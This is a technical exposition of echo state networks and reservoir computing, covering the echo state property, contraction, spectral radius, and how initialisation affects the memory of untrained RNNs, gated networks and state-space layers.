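An echo state network, like a neural prediction machine, keeps the dynamics of an untrained recurrent network, but it fits a weighted sum of the hidden units instead of counting which symbols follow each region of the state space. *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced the method as a way to avoid gradient training. Researchers call the untrained hidden layer the reservoir and the general approach reservoir computing. Reservoirs usually have more units than the networks that Tiňo and colleagues studied, and larger weights relative to the limit for contraction, so it is less obvious that their states are organized by input suffix.

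### Fitting the readout by regression

In the notation used for the Elman network, a basic echo state network computes

r(t) = tanh( W x(t) + V r(t−1) )

y(t) = U r(t)

The input weights W and recurrent weights V keep their random starting values, and training sets only U:

1. Draw V and W at random and multiply V by a constant to get a suitable memory length.
2. Run the network over the training sequence and discard the first steps, until the starting state no longer matters.
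3. Record the remaining states as the columns of a matrix R, and the desired outputs as the columns of a matrix D.
4. Choose the U that minimizes the total squared difference between U R and D.

Step 4 is linear regression. If R Rᵀ has an inverse, the solution is U = D Rᵀ (R Rᵀ)⁻¹, so training takes one pass through the data.

In Jaeger's introductory example, the input is a sine wave and the desired output is half its seventh power. He used 100 units, made 95% of the recurrent weights zero and set the rest to 0.4 or −0.4. After 300 training steps, of which he discarded the first 100, the mean squared error on new data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. (He used a tanh output unit and undid the tanh before the regression.)

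For next-symbol prediction, the desired output is the one-hot code of the next symbol. The regression then estimates next-symbol probabilities, although some estimates may be negative and need correcting. With 16 units and four symbols, U has 64 weights, compared with 404 weights and thresholds in the fully trained Elman network.

A neural prediction machine clusters the states with K-means and can give a small cluster its own prediction, whereas a linear readout has to produce every prediction from one weighted sum per symbol. This is one reason why echo state networks need many units. Speed is one reason to study these networks, and *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) gives another, that they separate the effects of a network's architecture from those of learning.

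### The state as a function of the input history

The regression makes sense only if the same input history always leads to the same state. Jaeger calls this the echo state property. More precisely, a network has this property if, for every input sequence extending infinitely far into the past, any two state sequences that obey the update equation for that input agree on the present state.

The unit r' = 0.5r + 0.5x has the echo state property because its state is a sum of past inputs, with weights that halve with each step back in time. The unit r' = σ(8r + 8x − 4), which can store whether a 1 has occurred, does not. If its input has always been 0, its state may always have been near 0.02 or always near 0.98, so the input history does not determine the state.

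Jaeger proves that networks with the echo state property have fading memory, provided that inputs and states are bounded and the update is continuous. For any input history and any tolerance ε, there is a number of steps h such that any other history close enough to the first over the last h steps leads to a state within ε of the original. Distinct one-hot symbols are a fixed distance apart, so "close enough" means "identical" for them. Histories that share a long enough suffix therefore lead to arbitrarily close states, so every echo state network that reads symbols organizes its states by suffix.

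If a reservoir's state update is a contraction, two states are at most CⁿD apart after n shared symbols, where C < 1 is the contraction coefficient and D is the diameter of the state space. *Reservoir Computing for Learning in Structured Domains* (Gallicchio, 2011) derives this bound. Without contraction, the states may become close only after a very long shared suffix.

### Singular values and the spectral radius

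Jaeger gives two conditions for tanh networks without thresholds:

- If the largest singular value of V is below 1, the contraction condition for tanh units holds, so the network has the echo state property for all inputs.
- If the spectral radius of V is above 1, the network lacks the property whenever zero is an allowed input and it may start in any state.

The spectral radius of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It determines how vectors grow or shrink in the long run under repeated multiplication by the matrix. The largest singular value limits how much a vector can grow in a single step, and it is always at least as large as the spectral radius.

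Many users scale V until its spectral radius is slightly below 1, which satisfies neither condition. Jaeger proposed this as a heuristic because every standard network he had tried with a spectral radius below 1 had echo states. Two 2 × 2 matrices show why the rule often works and how it can fail.

| Rows of V | Spectral radius | Largest singular value | Echo state property |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2.12 | holds for every input |
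| (2, −2) and (2, −2) | 0 | 4 | fails for some constant inputs |

In the first network, unit 2 receives only its own state, multiplied by 0.5, so any difference in unit 2 at least halves at every step. Unit 1 also halves its own difference but adds up to twice the difference in unit 2, so the total difference can grow at first and can double in one step. After n steps, a starting difference of d in unit 2 contributes at most 4n × 0.5ⁿ × d to unit 1, which tends to 0. The network therefore forgets its starting state even though it fails the singular-value condition.

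In the second network, both units receive the same recurrent input, 2r₁ − 2r₂. With zero external input, they are equal after one step and zero after two. With a constant input of 2 to unit 1 and 10 to unit 2, unit 2 stays above 0.9999, so the recurrent term −2r₂ nearly cancels unit 1's external input. Unit 1 then approximately follows r₁' = tanh(2r₁), which has two stable states, near 0.96 and −0.96. The starting state permanently determines which one the network settles into, even though the spectral radius is 0. *Re-visiting the echo state property* (2012) also uses analytical examples to show that a spectral radius below 1 is not sufficient for the echo state property.

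A network with a spectral radius above 1 can still have the echo state property. Jaeger considers a single unit with recurrent weight 2 and inputs between 3 and 4. The state is at least −1, so the total input to the unit is at least 1, where the slope of tanh is at most 0.42. Each step therefore multiplies the distance between two states by at most 2 × 0.42 = 0.84. A network that reads one-hot symbols never receives a zero input either, so a spectral radius above 1 doesn't by itself prove that it lacks the property.

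For large random matrices, the largest singular value is about twice the spectral radius. Jaeger's 100-unit network for a switching task had a largest singular value of 0.89 and a spectral radius of 0.44. Keeping the largest singular value below 1, which guarantees contraction, therefore limits a typical random tanh reservoir to a spectral radius of about 0.5 and shortens its memory. Jaeger trained a 400-unit network to repeat the melody of "The House of the Rising Sun", whose 48 steps include eight identical values in a row. The network played it stably with a spectral radius of 0.79, 0.91 or 0.99, but not with 0.69, where the largest singular value was still 1.49.

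The suffix explanation for small networks applies less closely to reservoirs, because their memory can be much longer. Near the centre of the state space, a spectral radius of 0.9 shrinks the difference between two states by about 10% with each shared symbol, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 44 symbols. In the untrained 16-unit network, each shared symbol reduced typical distances by a factor of about four, so three or four symbols were enough. A reservoir can thus have the echo state property and still keep noticeable traces of symbols dozens of steps old. Strong inputs shorten this memory because they push the units into the flatter parts of tanh.

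### Suffix order in the main directions of a reservoir

In *A Markovian Characterization of Redundancy in Echo State Networks by PCA*, Gallicchio and Micheli (2010) looked for suffix order using principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They encoded ten symbols as the numbers 0.1 to 1.0, ran untrained reservoirs on random sequences and analysed 1,000 states from each.

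In a 100-unit reservoir with a largest singular value of 0.3, the first component followed the latest symbol almost linearly, and the second, third and fourth followed the symbols one, two and three steps earlier. Their plotted values range over roughly ±0.2, ±0.03, ±0.006 and ±0.0008, so each symbol moves the state five to eight times less than the one after it. The spectral radius of such a reservoir is about 0.15, which predicts a factor of 6.5 per step. The bound based on the singular value guarantees only a factor of 3.3.

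Even with a singular value of 0.9, three components accounted for 99.4% of the variance, so most of the 100 units were redundant. Smaller singular values concentrated the variance further. Gallicchio and Micheli attribute the redundancy to the Markovian organization. Each component matched one position partly because of the input code, since a symbol coded as a single number can move the state in only one main direction. One-hot codes for ten symbols would need up to ten directions per position.

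### Comparisons with variable-length Markov models

The researchers who studied architectural bias soon adopted echo state networks. In their 2004 article *Approaches Based on Markovian Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Makula, Čerňanský and Beňušková presented them as one of several techniques that use this bias. Another was to replace the readout with a prediction model.

Čerňanský and Tiňo then compared echo state networks on symbolic sequences with VLMMs, with models designed around the Markovian bias, and with recurrent networks trained by advanced algorithms. Their experiments supported the claim that a reservoir organizes symbolic input by suffix.

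Counting parameters suggests why the number of reservoir units plays a role similar to the number of VLMM contexts. A linear readout can give each of M contexts its own freely chosen prediction only if their state vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least M units, or M − 1 if the readout has a constant term. With four symbols, a readout from 300 units has 1,200 weights, while a VLMM with 300 contexts has 900 free probabilities. However, a VLMM adds a context where the next symbol depends on it, whereas a random reservoir adds another mixture of the whole recent past, regardless of the task.

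In 2008 the two researchers tried several simplifications of the reservoir. They reported that the reservoir sometimes only stores its inputs and has a negligible advantage over much simpler methods, which could handle many tasks on which others had used echo state networks. Good performance on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a reservoir does anything more than store recent inputs.

### Tasks that contraction makes easy or hard

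Gallicchio's thesis tests how far contraction alone determines success. It describes two artificial tasks in which the network reads a random string of 50 to 100 symbols and then outputs a number. One chapter has nearly the same title as *Architectural and Markovian factors of echo state networks*, an article he published with his supervisor (Gallicchio and Micheli, 2011).

In the "Markovian" task, the target is a weighted sum of the symbols' codes, with weight 1 for the latest symbol, 1/2 for the one before it, then 1/4, and so on. In the "anti-Markovian" task, the weights are reversed, so the first symbol has weight 1 and the latest has almost none. Gallicchio rescaled both targets to lie between −1 and 1.

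A single linear unit with a recurrent weight of 0.5 computes the first target exactly, up to scale, because its state is the same weighted sum of the inputs. Its test error was practically zero, and larger nonlinear reservoirs did worse. Gallicchio acknowledges that he designed the task to match the network. The result shows that for a sufficiently Markovian target, the right contraction coefficient matters more than reservoir size.

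No reservoir solved the reversed task. Single units had a mean squared error of about 0.14, the same as always predicting the average of the training targets. With 500 connected units and varied input weights, the error rose to about 15, far outside the range of the targets. Gallicchio attributes this to overfitting, which is plausible since the readout had as many weights as there were training strings.

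Contraction explains much of this failure. With a coefficient of 0.5, the trace of the first symbol in a 50-symbol string has shrunk to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ by the end. But the task is also hard because the strings differ in length and Gallicchio describes no marker for where they begin, so even a network with perfect memory would have to identify which symbol came first. The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of contraction.

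Gallicchio found a similar pattern in detecting misfires in a ten-cylinder engine. About 90% of the events were normal, so always answering "normal" gave an error rate of 10.2%. A single unit did no better at any contraction coefficient, and 100 units did worse. Other researchers had done well on this task with trained recurrent networks. Gallicchio treats it as a real example of a task unsuited to echo state networks, but his experiment doesn't show whether the difficulty comes from memory, the rarity of misfires or the linear readout.

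### What larger reservoirs add beyond recency

On three other tasks, 100 units did better than one at every contraction coefficient, so recency alone couldn't account for the results. The first task is to predict the Mackey-Glass series, a chaotic signal generated by an equation with a delay. The second is to reproduce the output of the NARMA system, which depends on its own last ten values and on the product of the inputs one and ten steps back. The third is to predict the intensity of a chaotic laser, with real numbers as inputs instead of symbols.

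Gallicchio tested four sources of variety within a reservoir: different input weights, different time scales, nonlinear interactions between units, and a larger set of nonlinear features for the readout. He kept the contraction coefficient at 0.9 throughout. The table gives mean squared test errors over ten repetitions.

| Reservoir | Mackey-Glass | NARMA | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 identical, unconnected units | 1 × 10⁻² | 0.011 | 0.070 |
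| 500 unconnected units, varied input weights | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0076 | 0.049 |
| 500 unconnected units, varied input weights and time scales | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0016 | 0.012 |
| 500 connected units, varied input weights | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0003 | 0.0054 |
| 200 connected units feeding 500 static units, varied input weights | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0005 | 0.0013 |

The units in the first reservoir are identical and all compute the same value, so the reservoir is equivalent to a single unit. A few bad runs inflate its error on Mackey-Glass, but the improvement in later rows is far too large to result from those runs alone.

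Multiple time scales help because the readout can combine units that forget at different speeds. Suppose two linear units have recurrent weights of 0.5 and 0.8, and both add the current input with weight 1. An input from k steps ago contributes 0.5ᵏ to the first unit and 0.8ᵏ to the second. If the readout subtracts the first unit from the second, the latest input cancels out, and the inputs from one to four steps ago have weights of 0.30, 0.39, 0.39 and 0.35. The output then depends mostly on inputs a few steps old, although the latest input still moves the state the most. Distances between states therefore don't determine what a readout can use. Isolating much older inputs takes large readout weights of opposite signs, which also amplify noise.

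A linear reservoir with a linear readout computes a weighted sum of past inputs, however many units it has, so changing the latest symbol has the same effect whatever came before. In the two-symbol source that Ron and colleagues used, changing the latest symbol from 0 to 1 lowers the probability that the next symbol is 0 from 0.75 to 0.50 if the symbol before it was 0, but raises it from 0.25 to 0.50 if that symbol was 1. A weighted sum cannot produce both changes, but adding a nonlinear unit makes them possible. A tanh unit that adds the two symbols outputs 0, 0.76 or 0.96 for sums of 0, 1 or 2, so the second 1 has a smaller effect than the first. A linear readout can produce all four probabilities from this unit, the two symbols and a constant.

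The static units in the last row test whether this nonlinear mixing needs recurrence. They apply tanh to random combinations of the reservoir's state and have no memory of their own. On the laser task, five recurrent units feeding 500 static ones had an error of 0.0056, about the same as 500 recurrent units. Much of the benefit of a large reservoir on that task therefore comes from giving the readout more nonlinear functions of a short memory. On NARMA, 500 connected recurrent units remained slightly better than the version with static units.

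Jaeger recommended sparse connections to get varied dynamics. In Gallicchio's tests, reservoirs with 5% of the possible connections did almost exactly as well as fully connected ones, with errors of 0.0056 and 0.0054 on the laser task. Sparse connections reduce the computation needed to run a reservoir, but they don't seem to make its dynamics more varied.

### Cycles and stacked layers

In *Minimum Complexity Echo State Network*, Rodan and Tiňo respond to the criticism that building a reservoir depends too much on randomized trials. They connect the units in a ring, give every recurrent connection the same weight, and use input weights that differ only in sign. Gallicchio describes the results as very promising.

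The ring's recurrent matrix moves every value one place along and multiplies it by c, so all its eigenvalues and singular values have absolute value c. The usual rule (spectral radius below 1) is therefore the same as the condition that guarantees contraction (largest singular value below 1), and any positive c below 1 guarantees contraction with tanh units.

In a linear ring, an input from k steps ago appears in the state as the pattern of input signs, shifted by k places and multiplied by cᵏ. If the shifted patterns are linearly independent, a readout can separate inputs from as many delays as there are units. If all the signs are the same, shifting changes nothing, and a ring of any size stores no more than a single unit would.

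The reservoir can be described as a temporal feature space, a fixed set of functions of past inputs that the readout combines. In a linear reservoir with input weights w and recurrent matrix V, readout weights u give the input from k steps ago a total weight of u · Vᵏw. The matrix V, whether random or designed, therefore determines which weightings of past inputs are possible, and training selects one of them. In a 100-unit ring whose connections all have weight c = 0.9, the input from 20 steps ago remains at 12% of its initial strength, in a direction that the readout can separate from newer inputs.

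Stacking reservoirs is another way to lengthen the memory. The first 2 × 2 matrix above is the smallest example, because unit 1 receives input from unit 2 but sends none back. An input to unit 2 fades there by half at each step, while its effect on unit 1 is as strong after two steps as after one. *Echo State Property of Deep Reservoir Computing Networks* (Gallicchio and Micheli, 2017) found that higher layers contract less than lower ones and that short-term memory grows with the number of layers. *Deep Reservoir Computing* (Gallicchio, Micheli and Pedrelli, 2017) also reports that layers develop different time scales.

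More recent designs use separate components for memory and nonlinear processing. Reservoir memory networks combine a linear memory cell with a nonlinear reservoir. SciML, which develops open-source scientific software, lists a residual version from 2025 in its documentation.

### Feedback from the trained readout

Some echo state networks also send their output back into the reservoir through random weights F. With linear outputs, the effective recurrent matrix is then V + F U, so training the readout weights U changes the dynamics even though V and F keep their random initial values.

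Jaeger's switching task shows how much feedback can matter. The network had 20 input channels, and its outputs had to indicate which channel had last received a pulse. Pulses came about once every 50 steps on average, and the network had to hold its answer between them. The reservoir's largest singular value was 0.89, so without feedback it was a contraction and would gradually have forgotten each pulse. After training with feedback, the network had a stable state for each channel, and its mean squared errors were at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ on outputs of 0.5 and −0.5.

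No definite memory machine can do this for pulses arbitrarily far apart. An echo state network with output feedback is therefore unsuitable as an untrained baseline, even though all its recurrent and input weights are random. A baseline meant to contain only architectural bias needs a readout that does not feed back into the states.

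## Initialisations and architectures that weaken the effect

Suffix order in an untrained network depends on contraction, which the early experiments achieved with a few dozen logistic units and small weights. Most recurrent networks now start from other weights, usually chosen so that an early symbol still affects the state many steps later. Strong contraction wipes out that effect, along with the training gradient, which travels back through the same maps. Initialisations that are better for training therefore tend to weaken the Markovian bias.

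### Failed, slow and input-dependent contraction

Engineers who use recurrent networks for control write the contraction condition in a slightly more general form, as in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025). Two states p₀ and q₀ that then read the same n symbols must satisfy

‖pₙ − qₙ‖ ≤ K ρⁿ ‖p₀ − q₀‖

with ρ below 1. The constant K can exceed 1, in which case the distance may grow for a few steps before it shrinks. The suffix argument survives this, but it needs longer suffixes.

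Researchers often confuse three ways a network can depart from fast contraction. It may not contract at all, so that a difference between two states persists or grows no matter how many symbols they share. It may contract slowly, with ρ at 0.99 or 0.999, in which case its states are still sorted by suffix in principle, but the relevant suffix may be longer than any sequence in the data. Or it may contract under some inputs but not others.

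The logistic unit r' = σ(8r + 8x − 4), which stores whether a 1 has occurred, shows the dependence on input. Reading a 1 moves every possible state above 0.98, so two histories whose shared suffix contains a 1 end up less than 0.02 apart. If the shared suffix is all 0s, they may stay in different stable states. *A state-space characterization of reliability in FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons and networks* (2025) handles such cases by defining contraction regions. The distance between two trajectories shrinks exponentially while both stay in the same region, but is not guaranteed to shrink otherwise.

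### PyTorch's default for tanh networks

According to PyTorch's documentation, *RNNCell*, an Elman network with tanh units, by default draws every weight and threshold from a uniform distribution between −1/√N and 1/√N, where N is the number of hidden units. The standard deviation is 1/√(3N). By the large-matrix estimates, the spectral radius of V is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and its largest singular value is about 1.15. Neither estimate depends on N, because the range shrinks as the network grows.

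The slope of tanh reaches 1, so the contraction condition fails, and a single step can stretch some differences between states by up to 15%. Two steps in a row shrink all differences, at least near the centre of the state space, because the largest singular value of V² is about 0.87. For V³ it is about 0.59. The default initialisation also keeps the states near the centre. With 128 units and one-hot inputs, the total input to a unit is typically about 0.1, where the slope of tanh is about 0.99.

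A formula from Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs*, gives the typical rate of forgetting. It comes from mean-field theory, which replaces the many random inputs to a unit with a single Gaussian variable z. If the recurrent weights have variance g²/N, then each shared symbol multiplies the squared distance between two nearby states by

χ = g² × (average of the squared slope of tanh at z)

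With PyTorch's default initialisation, g² is 1/3 and the slope is close to 1, so χ is about 1/3 and the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.58 per symbol. It takes eight or nine shared symbols to reduce a difference a hundredfold, compared with three or four in the 16-unit logistic network. Two states are typically about 1.0 apart if their latest symbols differ, 0.58 if only the latest agrees and 0.33 if the last two agree. The clusters are still nested, but they are much closer together relative to their size.

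The derivation assumes untied weights, so the network draws a new random V at every step. Chen and colleagues compared the theory with simulations that reused the same V and found quantitative differences but the same overall picture. They also concluded that input noise destroys the ordered phase, in which states converge, but this applies to two copies of a network that read different sequences. When two histories share a suffix, the network reads the same symbols over that suffix, so its states can still converge completely.

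### Orthogonal and identity matrices

Keras's `SimpleRNN` layer initialises the same kind of network with an orthogonal recurrent matrix and zero thresholds. All singular values of an orthogonal matrix are 1, so it preserves distances between states. The network forgets only because the slope of tanh is below 1 wherever a unit's total input is not 0. Any two different states therefore get closer at each step, given the same input, but no single factor below 1 bounds the shrinkage for every pair.

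The inputs determine how fast the network forgets. With 128 units, a four-symbol alphabet and Keras' default input weights, the mean-field formula predicts that the difference between two hidden states shrinks by about 8% per shared symbol, so a hundredfold reduction takes nearly 60 symbols. With 1,024 units it takes about 150, because Keras gives larger layers smaller input weights, which keep their units closer to the steepest part of tanh. If the input is zero, forgetting is slower than exponential, and the typical activation after t steps is about 1/√(2t), which is still 0.02 after 1,000 steps.

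Slow forgetting of this kind satisfies some definitions of contraction. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) defines state forgetting as a property that resembles Jaeger's fading memory and sets no rate. Knowing only that a network has this property is therefore not enough to tell whether its state is determined by five symbols or five thousand.

Orthogonal matrices are popular because they weaken the suffix effect. Chen and colleagues look for dynamical isometry, which requires the singular values of the network's long-run derivative to stay close to 1, so signals neither fade nor explode. In a plain tanh network, they find it only with orthogonal weights at the boundary between forgetting and chaos.

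Initialising the recurrent weights to the identity matrix can remove the organisation of states by suffix altogether. A single linear unit, r' = r + x, that starts at 0 counts 1s and ignores their order, so the histories 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both lead to the state 2. In the contracting unit r' = 0.5r + 0.5x, the same histories lead to 0.375 and 0.1875. A network of rectified linear units with an identity matrix behaves like the counter as long as its units stay positive, so its untrained states are structured by how often each symbol has occurred.

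### Gated networks

LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs) control forgetting with gates, which are logistic units whose outputs multiply other activations. A GRU mixes its old state with a new candidate, keeping the old state where its update gate is near 1 and replacing it where the gate is near 0. An LSTM has a separate cell state, and its forget gate sets the fraction of each cell's value that is kept at each step.

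Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, analyse both types with random weights and constant input. Near the zero state, the slowest-fading component of a difference is multiplied at each step by

GRU: u + (1 − u) s g

LSTM: f + i o g

Here u, s, f, i and o are the values of the update, reset, forget, input and output gates when only their thresholds act on them, and g² is again N times the variance of the recurrent weights that feed the candidate. The state is stable if the factor is below 1.

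PyTorch's source code draws every parameter of these networks, including the thresholds, from the range ±1/√N. In a large network, all gates then start near 0.5, and g is 0.58. Keras' *LSTM* by default adds 1 to the threshold of the forget gate, according to the R documentation *layers rnn*. The table applies the two formulas to PyTorch's weights and varies only the threshold of the gate that controls forgetting.

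| Threshold of update or forget gate | GRU factor | Symbols for a hundredfold reduction | LSTM factor | Symbols for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.64 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.88 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 134 | 1.10 | never |

With all thresholds near 0, an untrained gated network forgets about as fast as PyTorch's tanh network. A threshold of 1 makes the LSTM's memory more than three times as long. At a threshold of 3, the GRU's zero state is stable but the LSTM's is not. The GRU's stability condition simplifies to s g < 1, which does not contain the update gate, so a GRU can have an arbitrarily long memory and remain stable. In the LSTM's condition the terms add, and with these weights the zero state becomes unstable once the forget threshold passes about 1.8.

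These are estimates for small states. Can and colleagues also show that large weights into the update or forget gate create slow components even with zero thresholds. The gates then act almost as switches, and about half of them are open at a given step and hold their units' values. Which gates are open depends on the state and the input, so suffixes of the same length can erase different amounts of the past.

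Gilboa, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs*, tested whether such time scales matter for training. They gave networks a handwritten digit followed by random noise and asked for the digit at the end. The longest sequence length at which training succeeded tracked the untrained network's predicted forgetting time and was usually a few times as long. The agreement was closest when they trained with untied weights. In their theory, dynamical isometry holds in the limit where the recurrent weights go to zero and the forget threshold goes to infinity, so that the state hardly changes from one symbol to the next.

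### Large random weights and chaos

In 1988, Sompolinsky and colleagues used mean-field theory to study large, ungated networks with random connections. Without input, the zero state of a random tanh network is stable while the spectral radius is below 1. Above 1, a large network becomes chaotic, and two nearly identical states move apart exponentially until they reach the limits of the state space. In this regime, a shared suffix does not make the states converge.

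Input can suppress this chaos. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) found that trajectories from different starting states under the same input separated more slowly as the input became stronger. Fluctuating input pushes more units into the flat parts of tanh and breaks up the correlations between successive states that help differences to grow.

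By a rough estimate from the mean-field formula, random inputs to a network with a spectral radius of 1.5 need a standard deviation of about 0.4 at each unit to bring χ below 1. PyTorch's default input weights for 128 units have a standard deviation of only 0.05, so one-hot symbols at that scale would leave such a network chaotic. The input also has to reach enough units. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) derives a critical proportion of input-receiving units, below which the chaos persists however much the input is amplified.

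If a chaotic network has large input weights, its states still cluster by latest symbol, even though the influence of older symbols does not fade. Such clusters therefore do not prove contraction.

In GRUs, forgetting and chaos can coexist. Can and colleagues find that in GRUs without thresholds, the zero state is stable for g below 2, but for g between √2 and 2, strong reset-gate weights add chaotic solutions elsewhere in the state space. Whether two histories converge then depends on where their states were when the shared suffix began. PyTorch's value of g, 0.58, is well below this range.

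Some recurrent models are now designed to contract. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) gives a condition under which a recurrent cell contracts for every input, and uses it to construct a contracting GRU. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), on robot control, uses recurrent equilibrium networks, which can be parameterised to guarantee contraction. In such models the suffix argument holds for all parameter values, so training can change how fast the model forgets, within the permitted range, but cannot remove the bias.

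### State-space layers

A state-space layer such as S4 uses a linear recurrence. Its state x follows the continuous equation x' = A x + B u, where u is the input, and advances by a time step Δ for each symbol. A nonlinear function follows the recurrence but does not feed back into it, so the rate of forgetting depends only on A and Δ, not on the input.

S4 starts with a matrix called HiPPO. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, interpret the resulting state as coefficients that describe the input history as a sum of Legendre polynomials, on a time axis that compresses the distant past exponentially. *Efficient State Space Model via Fast Tensor Convolution and Block Diagonalization* (2024) gives the matrix, which is triangular with −1, −2, −3 and so on down the diagonal, so the slowest component of the state shrinks by a factor of about e^(−Δ) per symbol.

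HiPPO is also a contraction in the strict sense. The printed entries give A + Aᵀ = −I − BBᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. The squared length of a difference d between two states changes at the rate dᵀ(A + Aᵀ)d, which is at most −‖d‖². With exact discretization, each symbol multiplies the length of every difference by at most e^(−Δ/2), so differences cannot grow even temporarily.

A small Δ makes the contraction very slow. *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (2021) draws Δ at random for each copy of the recurrence, from a range that spans a factor of 100 and covers the sequence lengths in the data. The slowest component takes 46 symbols to shrink a hundredfold when Δ is 0.1, and 4,600 when Δ is 0.001. With a state of 64 numbers and Δ = 0.001, changing the symbol 100 steps back moves the state about 30% as far as changing the symbol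 one step back. In PyTorch's default tanh network, the corresponding fraction is around 10⁻²⁴.

An untrained S4 layer is thus biased towards the broad shape of a long history and gives no special weight to the latest symbol. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) compared HiPPO with random Gaussian initial matrices on image classification and attributed S4's effectiveness mainly to HiPPO. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) examined units that peak at different delays, like the "time cells" that neuroscientists record in animals. HiPPO's peaks covered 45% of the delays and those of a different initialisation with a similar spectrum covered 44%, while randomly initialised models did not solve the task in this way. Anyone who finds such cells in a state-space model should first check what the initialisation contributed.

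For tasks that need long memory, *Autocorrelation Matters* (2024) recommends initialising the state matrix so that its eigenvalues have zero real part. A diagonal layer initialised this way preserves distances between states exactly, so it is neither contracting nor chaotic. Mamba's recurrence contracts for every symbol at initialisation, but the rate varies by symbol because Mamba computes Δ from the current input.

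### Measuring how fast a network forgets

All the rates above are estimates for idealized inputs, and measuring the rate in a particular network is easy:

1. Draw pairs of unrelated histories from the data, long enough for the network to lose its starting state if it is going to.
2. Continue both histories of a pair with the same suffix and record the distance between the two states after each shared symbol.
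3. Repeat this for a few hundred pairs and suffixes, and plot the distances against suffix length on a logarithmic scale, with the spread as well as the average.

A straight downward line means exponential forgetting, and its slope gives the rate. A line that rises before it falls means K is above 1. A curve that keeps flattening suggests forgetting slower than exponential, or a mixture of fast and slow components. If the distance levels off near its starting value, the network does not contract. If some pairs converge and others never do, contraction depends on the suffix or the starting states, and an average would hide this.

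In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding makes two states of ordinary size indistinguishable when they are less than about 10⁻⁷ apart. States in PyTorch's tanh network get this close after about 30 shared symbols.

The largest Lyapunov exponent summarises the plot in one number, the average logarithmic rate at which a tiny difference grows or shrinks along a trajectory. It can be estimated by multiplying a vector of length 1 at every step by the derivative of the new state with respect to the old one, recording the logarithm of its new length, and rescaling it to length 1. The exponent is the average of these logarithms. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues, 2020) uses a matrix of vectors to get all the exponents, averaging over ten sequences of 100 steps. This took about 4% of the time needed to train the network. An exponent of −0.55 means that a tiny difference is multiplied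 by about 0.58 per symbol on average. An exponent near 0 indicates very long memory, and a positive one indicates chaos.

The exponent describes only how tiny differences grow or shrink, so a negative value does not establish contraction. The logistic unit that stores a 1 has two stable states while it reads 0s. Its exponent is about −1.8 because small disturbances around either state die out quickly, but the two states never merge. This can be seen only by comparing histories that start far apart, so the plot should come first.

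An LSTM's memory passes through its cell state as well as its hidden activations, so the distance between states should include both. The LSTM derivative that Vogt and colleagues give holds the previous cell state fixed, which omits the path through the forget gate. Exponents computed from this derivative may therefore make the memory look shorter than it is.

### Transformers

A transformer computes the representation at each position from all earlier positions at once, through attention. It has no recurrent state map to contract repeatedly, so the argument for suffix order does not apply. Untrained transformers have other biases, which come from the attention mechanism, the position codes and the random embeddings, so they need their own controls.

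## What training changes in the state space

Training adjusts the input weights, the recurrent weights and the thresholds, which changes every fixed-input map f_s(r) = σ(V r + w_s + b). If the network starts from small weights, these maps are all contractions at first. Training can move and rescale them while they remain contractions. The states then keep their suffix order, but different distinctions dominate it. Training can also take some of the maps through a bifurcation, a qualitative change in the dynamics that occurs when a parameter passes a critical value. A bifurcation can let the network do something no definite memory machine can, such as store one bit for as long as necessary.

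### Moving the maps without a bifurcation

A symbol s affects the state map only through its column w_s of the input weights. If training makes the columns of two symbols equal, their maps become identical, and the state no longer depends on which of the two the network received. Moving the columns apart separates the symbols' regions of the state space. Larger recurrent weights lengthen the network's memory.

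Čerňanský, Makula and Beňušková's 2007 study is the best evidence that training regroups the symbols. Before training, the contexts in their Elman networks were strings of individual words, as in a VLMM. Training on recursive sentences reorganized the state space by word category and grammatical subcategory. The trained networks still made predictions as a VLMM does, but from contexts made up of categories.

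Grouping words by category gives a model more examples of each context. Suppose a language has 16 nouns and 16 verbs, half of each singular and half plural. Its sentences have the order noun, noun, verb, verb, and the first noun belongs to the last verb. To predict whether the last verb is singular or plural, a model needs the three words before it. The third word has to agree with the second, so there are 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 possible word contexts. If each word is replaced by its category (singular or plural noun or verb), there are only four. In 10,000 training sentences, each word context occurs about five times and each category context about 2,500 times.

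Equal columns within each of the four categories, such as singular nouns, would be enough to produce category contexts, and the maps could stay contractions. The researchers limit their conclusion to small depths of recursion, comparable to what people manage, where a finite memory suffices. That conclusion doesn't establish that the trained maps were still contractions, because a network with several stable states can also behave like a VLMM on shallow sentences.

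The study also helps answer an old doubt about Elman's tree of nouns and verbs, which is that averaging each word's states could produce categories without learning. A neural prediction machine avoids this artefact because it clusters individual states. The clusters followed words in the untrained networks and categories in the trained ones, so in these networks the categories came from training.

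### A second stable state

Take the logistic unit that stores whether a 1 has occurred, and let its recurrent weight w vary:

r' = σ( w r + w x − w/2 )

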